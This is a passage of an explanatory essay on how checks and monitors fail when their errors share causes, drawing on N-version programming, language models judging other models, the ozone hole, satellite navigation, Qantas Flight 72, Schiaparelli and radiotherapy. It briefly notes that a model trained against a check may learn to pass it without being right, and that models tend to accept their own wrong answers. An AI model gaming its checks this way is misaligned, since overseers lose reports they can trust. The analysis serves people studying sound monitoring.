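Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, where independence would imply fewer than one. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

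Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests. Version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of the same tests, although it failed less than 0.1 per cent of tests overall. Comparing their results might still have revealed some of these failures, because two versions can fail the same test with different wrong results.

The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson describe were mostly subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused two of the resulting programs to fail 231 and 37 tests, and all 37 were among the 231. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, not the specification.

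Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

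Geometry was again the main cause. Many of the faulty programs needed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. The points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all of them has a radius of about 5. A program with this fault can therefore wrongly report that the points don't fit inside the smaller circle.

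Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 tests, since without it the single-version average would be about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three members share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found similar results across 224 programming problems and twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given, and the figure was below 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference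 than changing the model.

### Self-checks and voting

In 1990, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall compared voting with structural checks in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. They hired 24 graduate students to add self-checks to existing versions of the anti-missile program. A self-check is code that tests whether a program's values make sense while the program runs. Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then read the program and added more.

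The self-checks found faults that voting among 28 versions had missed in tests on a million random inputs. The experimenters attributed this to the checks' access to the program's intermediate values, since voting compares only final results. Programs that reach an answer by different methods may have no corresponding intermediate values for a voter to compare.

But the students differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks that could have worked were in the wrong place in the code, and many others reported errors that didn't exist. Checks written from the specification alone were less effective than the combined set. This is consistent with the poor results of Daikon, which learned its rules from the faulty code, because the students could take their expectations from the specification and use the code only to decide where to test them.

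### How much a common cause matters

Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of errors. If they are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a common cause, so that 10 per cent of errors get past both checks for the same reason. Each check also misses another 10 per cent of all errors for reasons of its own, which is 11.1 per cent of the remaining 90. The share that both miss is

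0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111² ≈ 0.111

or about 11 per cent, nearly three times as many as with independent checks. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Number of checks | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, if half of each check's misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

With a common cause of failure, the two checks together will always miss at least 10 per cent of errors. Replacing the second check with a worse one that fails for different reasons would be better. If the first check misses 20 per cent of errors and an independent second check misses half, together they would miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

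This is a strong argument for structural checks, which often have low detection power but may not share the monitored system's weaknesses. However, to do better than the correlated check in this example, an independent check must catch at least about 45 per cent of errors. The type checks in the experiment on short Python programs caught 14 per cent of unintended mistakes. A check that weak would leave about 17 per cent of errors undetected even if it were fully independent.

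### Language models make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, on the assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

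Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Users who choose the two best models available may therefore get a pair that tends to make the same mistakes. Accurate models may agree this way because they mostly fail on questions that have one particularly tempting wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure from a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting often failed to pick it out.

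Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising result makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, so the large difference from human forecasters is more informative than the 0.77 alone.

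### One model checking another

Many developers use language models as judges, for instance to choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of such judges provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

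Kohli summarised the result with a standard formula. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The panel as a whole was right on 72 per cent of the questions, compared with about 94 per cent for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates.

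These figures may exaggerate the problem, because some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and a judge that disagrees with most of the annotators may have chosen another reasonable reading. But when Kohli accounted for shared difficulty by building the annotators' level of disagreement into the simulation, it explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap between 72 and 94.

More accurate judges can be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the better answer in 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8 per cent, a second judge is also wrong about six times in ten when the first is wrong.

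Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent but didn't always make it more accurate. The errors of the top commercial models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five smaller open-weight models. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for the panel of three. But majority voting was 93.3 per cent accurate with the panel of three and 91.5 per cent accurate with the mixed panel, because the smaller models were wrong much more often. The smaller models might be more useful for raising alarms than for voting, though they would also raise many false alarms.

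To see the effect on a monitor, suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and the second checks the first by answering the same questions and flagging every difference. For the right-hand column of the table, suppose also that the second model is wrong on six in ten of the first model's errors, roughly as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer six times in ten, as Kim and colleagues found.

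| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | about 3 | 36 |
| Errors caught | about 97 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 of 900 | 40 of 900 |

The correlated check misses about ten times as many errors. It also raises fewer than half as many false alarms, because the second model is more often right when the first is. Someone who reviewed only the alarms would think the correlated check was better. The missed errors would show up only in a sample of outputs that passed the check.

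Models are especially poor at checking their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), each model judged six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Starting a new conversation or hiding the author's name therefore doesn't make the check independent.

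One experiment appears to show that leading models make quite different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether work met written criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks.

Whether an overlap of 16.1 per cent is low depends on how often the models were wrong. Suppose the overlap is the number of errors two models share, divided by the number made by either. Two independent models that are each wrong on 10 per cent of cases would then have an overlap of about 5 per cent. Chance would produce an overlap of 16.1 per cent if each were wrong on about 28 per cent. If their error rates were lower, the overlap would mean that the models share more mistakes than chance would produce, though probably fewer than in Hossain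 and colleagues' experiment. Individual habits may also affect models' judgements more when they apply written criteria. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in the coding tasks as requirements.

Training can also undermine a check, because a model trained to satisfy it may learn to pass without being right.

### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

The opposite failure is a check that flags something true. The best-known example is the Antarctic ozone hole. In the popular version, NASA's software discarded low ozone readings from the Nimbus 7 satellite as errors, and NASA missed the hole until British scientists discovered it from the ground.

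Richard McPeters and Pawan Bhartia, who worked on the satellite data at NASA, give a different account. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but did not delete them. (At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick.) Nobody had reliably reported a value below 180 before 1983. The limit was therefore based on a belief about how the atmosphere usually behaves, and no physical law ruled out lower values.

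In 1984, the NASA team noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings from October 1983. The instrument might have been faulty, so they looked at measurements from the ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units, which suggested that the satellite was wrong, but the station's own figures were wrong. The team eventually decided that the low readings were real and submitted a paper to a conference in Prague in August 1985.

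By then, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had published their discovery in *Nature* in May 1985. Their instruments at Halley Bay showed that average October ozone had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984.

McPeters and Bhartia had an interest in correcting a story that made their team look careless. But the conference paper's title refers to unusually low ozone in October 1983 and 1984, which supports their account. As in the popular version, the software treated true readings as suspect and the British team published first. But the readings were not lost, and people at NASA had noticed them.

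Halley Bay is a single place, but the satellite had measured the whole region. Because its data had been kept, NASA scientists could show in 1986 that the loss covered an area the size of the continent. Software that deleted every reading below 180 would have removed the strongest evidence and left gaps in the map.

Using a fixed limit may also have delayed the discovery. Ozone had been falling for years, and a fixed limit gives no warning until values cross it. A cumulative sum of the differences from earlier Octobers might have raised an alarm sooner, although natural year-to-year variation would have made its threshold hard to set.

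### AI answers that were right after all

An AI system's answer can also be right when it contradicts what experts expect. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which specialists supplied with their own solutions. The researchers asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess and graded each agent by comparing its numbers with the specialists'.

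GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of the answers right. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use. A correct answer to either could differ from the specialist's number, so the final grading accepts more than one answer to each.

An answer key is a second-source check, and the stronger the model being checked, the larger the share of alarms caused by errors in the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of the 50 problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 54 per cent, would disagree with the key about 25 times, and errors in the key would cause only one or two of these disagreements. A model that gets 49 of the 50 right would disagree with the same key about four times, and errors in the key would cause about three of these.

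A recent result on multiplying large numbers contradicted a belief that experts had held for decades. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough. For numbers with a million binary digits, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed the conjecture with an algorithm in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

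Schönhage and Strassen also suspected that no method could be faster, but nobody had proved it. *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*, the French research agency CNRS's announcement of the algorithm, described this as an unsolved problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey, who co-developed the earlier algorithm, wrote in a note that month that n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible.

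A reviewer who rejected every claim to multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps would have been right every time for 55 years. That record is weak evidence that the rule is true, because until 2026 every claim it was applied to was wrong. But mathematicians can prove that multiplication takes at least about n steps, because a method that skips digits can't give the right product for every pair of numbers. A reviewer can safely reject any claim to do it in fewer.

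### When a check may reject an output

A single check can safely reject an output that breaks an exact law or a proved limit, as long as that law or limit clearly applies. For example, it can reject an invoice that has no discount and doesn't add up. The mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong, so the monitor should reject the figures as a set instead of correcting one of them.

The other expectations should only prompt a second look. They include the lowest value ever recorded, the normal speed of a pedestrian, an unproved conjecture, an expert's answer key and another model's answer. All of these can help flag errors, but a correct output can contradict any of them, and the rare correct outputs that do may be the most important. If a monitor deletes those outputs automatically, nobody will find out that the expectation was false.

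A second look need not delay an urgent response. When a car's perception system reports something implausible, the car can slow down before anyone knows whether the report is right. Slowing down does little harm if the report was correct, so even an uncertain expectation can justify it. Deleting the reading or permanently replacing it with a more plausible value is harder to justify.

The second look also needs a source that is likely to fail for different reasons, which is why agreement between different types of sensor matters in nuclear warning. Another language model is a poor choice if it tends to make the same mistakes. A calculation, a measurement or a person who works from the original data will often be better. But an independent source can still be wrong, as the South Pole station showed, so the reviewer has to investigate both sources when they disagree.

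It also helps to look at flagged outputs together. One ozone reading below 180 units could easily have been a glitch, but many such readings from the same month more likely had a single cause, either a fault in the instrument or a change in the atmosphere. A monitor should therefore keep every flagged output, with its time and place, and raise a separate alarm when the number of flags suddenly increases.

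## The record of built-in checks in navigation, aircraft, spacecraft and radiotherapy

The records of checks in navigation receivers, aircraft, spacecraft and radiotherapy clinics describe real faults and their consequences. They leave out faults that nobody noticed, so they are better evidence of how a check can fail than of how often it does.

### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its distance from several satellites by timing their signals. Four satellites give just enough equations to solve for the four unknowns, which are the receiver's three position coordinates and its clock error. Each additional satellite provides a spare equation, which lets the receiver test whether all the distances fit a single position. Aviation engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). They have known about it since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM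 milestone 2 report*, a joint American and European study of its successor, advanced RAIM.

*Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* explains that a receiver needs five satellites to detect a fault in one of them and six to exclude the faulty one. With four, a false distance produces a wrong position that still fits all four distances. With five, there is one residual, and a large enough fault pushes it over the threshold. But the receiver can't tell which satellite is at fault, because whichever one it drops, the other four will fit some position perfectly. With six, dropping one leaves five, which still have a residual, and that residual returns to near zero only when the receiver drops the faulty satellite.

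The American standard for aviation receivers, RTCA DO-229, allows about one false alarm in three million tests. The receiver may miss at most one in 1,000 of the faults that push the position error past a set limit, about 556 metres for a basic approach. If the noise is normally distributed and there is one spare satellite, the false-alarm requirement puts the threshold at about 5.1 standard deviations. A fault must then shift the residual by about 8.2 standard deviations for the receiver to catch it 99.9 per cent of the time.

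Smaller faults can get through, so the receiver also calculates how large a position error an undetected fault could cause with the satellites now in view. If that error exceeds the limit, the receiver warns the pilot that it can't monitor the position. The flicker rule for video and the PoseBusters tests for molecules give no such warning.

Advanced RAIM is meant to guide aircraft vertically as well, which requires tighter limits. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1* requires vertical errors to stay within 4 metres 95 per cent of the time. It allows faults too small to detect reliably to cause vertical errors above 15 metres no more than 0.001 per cent of the time.

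The six-satellite rule assumes that only one satellite is faulty. Yang, Knight and colleagues say in *Optimal Fault Detection and Exclusion Applied in GNSS Positioning* that RAIM often needs to consider only a single fault, and they study the risk of excluding the wrong satellite. With five satellites, a second fault can cancel the first in the only residual, as the two errors in the pipe example did. With six, two faults can't normally cancel in both residuals, so the receiver will raise an alarm if the errors are large enough. But if the two errors happen to cancel when a particular healthy satellite is left out, the receiver may then drop that satellite and keep both faulty ones.

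A common cause can make the errors of all the satellites match. Suppose the operators gave every satellite the same wrong figure for the Earth's rotation. The satellites' reported positions and the receiver's calculated position would all shift around the globe by the same angle, so every residual would stay near zero.

A second satellite system can expose this kind of error. Advanced RAIM compares the position from all satellites with positions calculated from smaller groups. With 30 satellites, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three that might be faulty, too many to test comfortably. Walter, Blanch and Enge (2014), in *Reduced Subset Analysis for Multi-Constellation ARAIM*, propose ignoring many of the less likely combinations and covering other multiple faults by leaving out an entire system, such as GPS.

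Using more satellites also makes faults more likely. One system usually provides five to ten signals at a given place, and several systems together provide 25 to 35. If each satellite has a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty at any moment, going from 8 satellites to 30 makes a single fault nearly four times as likely and two independent faults about 16 times as likely.

Advanced RAIM requires an estimate of how often satellites fail, and new systems may fail more often than mature ones. Alonso Alonso estimated the rates from field data in *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM*, counting a Galileo satellite as faulty when its error exceeded 39.78 metres. One of the analyses covers five years but leaves out the first six months of service, so it may understate the rate for a system that is just starting up. This kind of record is unusually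 complete because researchers can calculate afterwards where each satellite was, and so count errors that no receiver flagged.

Some newer methods give less weight to distances that disagree with the rest instead of raising an alarm. They improve the position estimate when large errors are common. However, *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) notes that their rates of missed faults and false alarms can be hard to bound.

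### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its computers abruptly pushed the nose down. The movement threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 on board, 12 of them seriously.

The computers were reacting to a false angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wings. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift, so the computers lower the nose. Three units supplied the angle, and one had begun mixing brief false readings, called spikes, with correct ones. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. The unit marked the spikes as valid data, much as an AI system might attach high confidence to a wrong answer. Its self-tests were not designed to detect this fault.

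For most quantities, the computers used the middle one of the three units' values, so a single bad unit could do little harm. This worked less well for the angle of attack because two of the three sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft. On a test flight in December 1991, both were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus then redesigned the check to work as follows:

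- The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
- If either differed too much from the middle one of the three values, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a unit kept differing for more than one second, the computers ignored it for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without first checking it against the third unit.

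A spike shorter than one second therefore started the 1.2-second wait without getting the unit rejected. If another spike was present when the wait ended, it went straight into the average. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with these values:

| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
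| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (average) |

The computers would also have switched to a mode with a weaker automatic nose-down command if the value they used had exceeded 30 degrees. But averaging had already reduced 50.6 degrees to 26. Designers should therefore check the separate readings before combining them.

The ATSB lists other checks that would have helped in hindsight, including a comparison with pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. In steady flight with level wings, pitch minus angle of attack gives the angle of climb. With a pitch of about 2 degrees, an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees would mean that the aircraft was diving at about 48 degrees, when it was flying almost level. The ATSB also notes that every extra feature adds complexity and may introduce new errors, so designers need a reason to include it. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on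 any one flight, and it had assumed that no fault in a single unit could defeat the check.

The two flight recorders captured 42 and 46 spikes, and probably missed others because each sampled the angle only about once a second. The check filtered out almost all of them. The ATSB found only three flights with this fault, and on one of them the check let through spikes that made the aircraft dive. It knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours in which false data from one unit had made an A330 or the similar A340 dive, mostly because the units so rarely failed in this way. By the third flight, crews also had instructions for dealing with the fault.

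The first of the three flights was in September 2006, with the same aircraft and the same faulty unit as the accident flight two years later. False stall warnings sounded over a period of 30 minutes, but the aircraft flew normally. Airbus did not know about the fault until after the accident. If the computers had counted and reported the spikes they were filtering out, engineers might have found the fault sooner.

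The captain of Flight 72 noticed that his speed and altitude displays were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he relied on the steady instruments. This check against a second source worked, although the crew also had to deal with constant false warnings that they were flying too slowly or too fast.

### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. It crashed on 19 October after its computer calculated that it was below the ground. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of ESA's inquiry report, explains how this happened.

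The lander tracked its orientation by adding up the rotation its gyroscopes measured. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than they could measure. The gyroscopes set a flag, and while it was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The calculated orientation ended up almost upside down, wrong by about 165 degrees.

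The engineers had expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds. At 180 degrees per second, for example, a 15-millisecond flag would add an error of less than 3 degrees, while a 0.9-second flag would add more than 160 degrees.

The lander then switched on its radar, which measured the distance to the ground. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would give an altitude of −3.9 km.

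The software compared the radar data with the motion it had calculated from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any mismatch would come from a radar error, but the lander could not land without the radar. After five seconds, the software therefore used the radar data anyway and combined it with the wrong orientation.

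Because the calculated altitude was below the limit for the final descent, the lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters. The software was meant to turn them off when the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy became small. An altitude of −3.6 km on Mars corresponds to about −13,000 joules per kilogram, and a speed of 100 m/s adds only 5,000. The thrusters therefore shut down after 3 seconds instead of 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

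The inquiry recommended plausibility checks such as these:

- The calculated orientation must be possible.
- The altitude can't be negative.
- The vertical acceleration during the final descent can't be greater than gravity.
- The altitude can't change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second.
- Altitude or acceleration should follow the timeline planned before the flight.

The altitude rule is close to certain. The planned timeline is less certain, because a correct reading could depart from it if the atmosphere or the parachute behaved unexpectedly, as the parachute did. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not upside down, since an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky and received no echo.

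The inquiry also called for backup modes, because a lander can't stop in the air while someone investigates an alarm. It believed the lander could have used its radar to work out which way was down, and might still have landed softly.

On both Flight 72 and Schiaparelli, a check detected the error, but the software accepted bad data when a timer ran out. The designers included the timers because neither craft could do without the data for long. But suspect data doesn't become more reliable with time, so the software should have tested it again or switched to a source that had not failed the check.

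Tolker-Nielsen notes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds. Engineers would then probably never have discovered the weaknesses in the software's checks, and the mission would have been recorded as a success.

### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy clinics record many more errors than accident investigators do, because staff report mistakes they catch before anyone is harmed. A radiotherapy plan specifies where a machine will aim radiation and how much it will deliver. A physicist normally reviews the plan before treatment, and other staff make further checks before and during treatment.

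Ford and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two American clinics had reported voluntarily. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have had severe consequences. For each of these 292, the researchers judged which of 15 common checks could have caught the mistake. The physicist's review could have caught 63 per cent of them, and each of the other checks less than 50 per cent. Seven checks together could have caught 97 per cent, and adding more did not raise this figure.

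On average, four of the 15 checks could detect each severe incident, so a typical check could have caught about 27 per cent of them. The seven checks did much better because they looked at different things, including the plan, the patient's position and the radiation that passed through the patient. Some popular checks added little, including the test in which staff measure a complex treatment beam before the patient arrives.

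The study counted the errors that the checks could have caught, which is more than they would catch in practice. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined 356 potentially serious errors that had arisen before the physicist's review at one clinic. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them (51 per cent). Of these 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of those 125 (38 per cent).

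This suggests that the 97 per cent figure is optimistic. If four independent checks can each detect an error, but each does so only 38 per cent of the time, together they would catch about 85 per cent of such errors. An error that only one check can detect would be missed 62 per cent of the time.

Software would not get tired or skip a step. Gopan and colleagues estimated that automated plan checks could catch 29 per cent of the events in one clinic's records and 64 per cent of those in an international database. The share of errors a check catches therefore depends heavily on which errors a clinic makes or records.

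Human reviewers have a higher detection rate in tests with planted errors. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) used such errors to test the physicist's review in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, and Cancer Care Ontario (2020) cites research in which reviewers caught about two in three simulated errors. Reviewers may be more careful during a test, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

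Missing reports could also explain part of the difference. A physicist who spots a mistake may correct it without filing a report. If staff at the clinic had reported only half of the errors they caught in the review, the true number caught would be 94 instead of 47. With the 78 recorded misses, the detection power would be 55 per cent instead of 38. But some errors that passed the review may never have been found, and counting those would lower the figure.

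A second review can reveal some of these hidden errors. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* mentions a clinic where a second review found nothing. This could mean that the first review had caught everything, or that the second reviewer missed the same errors.

The 97 per cent figure has a similar problem. An incident can enter the database only if someone notices it, so errors that are hard to notice are underrepresented. The remaining 3 per cent, about nine incidents, therefore probably underestimates the share of severe errors that every standard check would miss.

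### Organ outlines drawn by AI

Before planning radiotherapy, staff outline the organs on a scan so that the plan can spare them from radiation. AI programs now draw many of these outlines. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* points out that these programs often provide no reliable measure of confidence. A check that doesn't need such a measure is therefore useful.

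One such check uses organ volume. In 2025, *A semi‐automated workflow for cohort‐wise preparation of radiotherapy data for dose‐response modeling* described a system that learns each organ's usual volume for men and women from hand-drawn outlines from 100 patients. It flags AI outlines whose volume falls outside the expected range.

If the volumes were independent and normally distributed, limits set two standard deviations either side of the average would flag about 4.6 per cent of correct outlines. More than a third of patients with ten outlined organs would then have at least one false alarm. The check would also pass an outline of the right volume in the wrong place, as the PoseBusters tests do with molecules.

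Other failures violate expectations that are more certain. Fan, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, found that the worst outlines of the liver, stomach and kidneys were broken into fragments or extended far into neighbouring organs. In 2026, *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* also found frequent overlaps between organs in the abdomen. A program can easily test whether a kidney is in one piece and whether two organs overlap. But if the AI puts the boundary between two organs in the wrong place, making one outline too large and the other too small, the outlines still don't overlap and the check passes.

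These two studies evaluated the outlines rather than a monitor. They show that some real failures have a form that simple rules could detect, but they don't report how often such rules would catch failures or raise false alarms.

Comparing an AI's outline with a hand-drawn one, a second-source check, can also mislead. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, published in August 2026, describes a patient with a partly collapsed lung. The AI's outline of the lung scored well on standard measures of agreement, but reviewers judged it a failure. They also accepted some outlines of the bladder and oesophagus that had scored badly. A volume check could also mislead for such a patient, because a correct outline of a collapsed lung may be unusually small.

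How much an error in an organ outline matters depends on its effect on the radiation dose, so a small error next to the beam can matter more than a large one further away. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* therefore uses predicted doses to help staff review outlines of organs in the brain.

People still do most of the checking, according to *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, a review published in September 2026. They have to approve the AI's organ outlines slice by slice, and they may come to trust the AI too much. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* warns of this automation bias and suggests that clinics track how often staff correct the outlines. A rise in corrections may show that the AI has got worse, but a fall could mean either that it has improved or that staff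 have stopped looking closely. To find out which, a clinic could have someone outline the organs in a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's version.

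## American nuclear false alarms, 1960 to 1980

Between 1960 and 1980, American warning systems reported several Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. Computers processed the data before it reached the command posts, but people made the final check. The officers on duty had a few minutes to compare each report with data from other sensors and with what they expected an attack to look like.

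### The warning chain

In June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate two false alarms from earlier that month. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe a warning system in which satellites first looked for the heat of rocket engines and compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars would then track the missiles. The PAVE PAWS radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would detect land-based missiles several minutes later, and a radar system called PARCS would pick them up near the end of their flight. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, while a submarine-launched one could take much less.

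Hart and Goldwater call this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". It is a second-source check, and the sources are fairly independent because they detect different things. A large fire might resemble a rocket engine in satellite data, but radar would find no missile to track. Space debris can produce a radar echo, but it has no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

Another structural check is whether warning systems detect an attack in the expected order. In June 1978, a computer error in the PARCS system led to a seven-minute emergency conference. William Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), Odom told Brzezinski that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence.

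Four command posts assessed the data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and PAVE PAWS. The other radars sent their data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays when the threat came from submarines, but received only NORAD's analysis of the BMEWS data.

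When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts conferred by telephone at one of three levels:

- In a **missile display conference**, the duty officers evaluated the data.
- A **threat assessment conference** brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect American forces.
- A **missile attack conference** would bring in the President.

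In 1979, the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. They averaged about seven conferences a day over the 18 months. The routine ones followed real physical signals or changes to the sensors. Faults in computers and communications equipment also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no record of these before June 1980.

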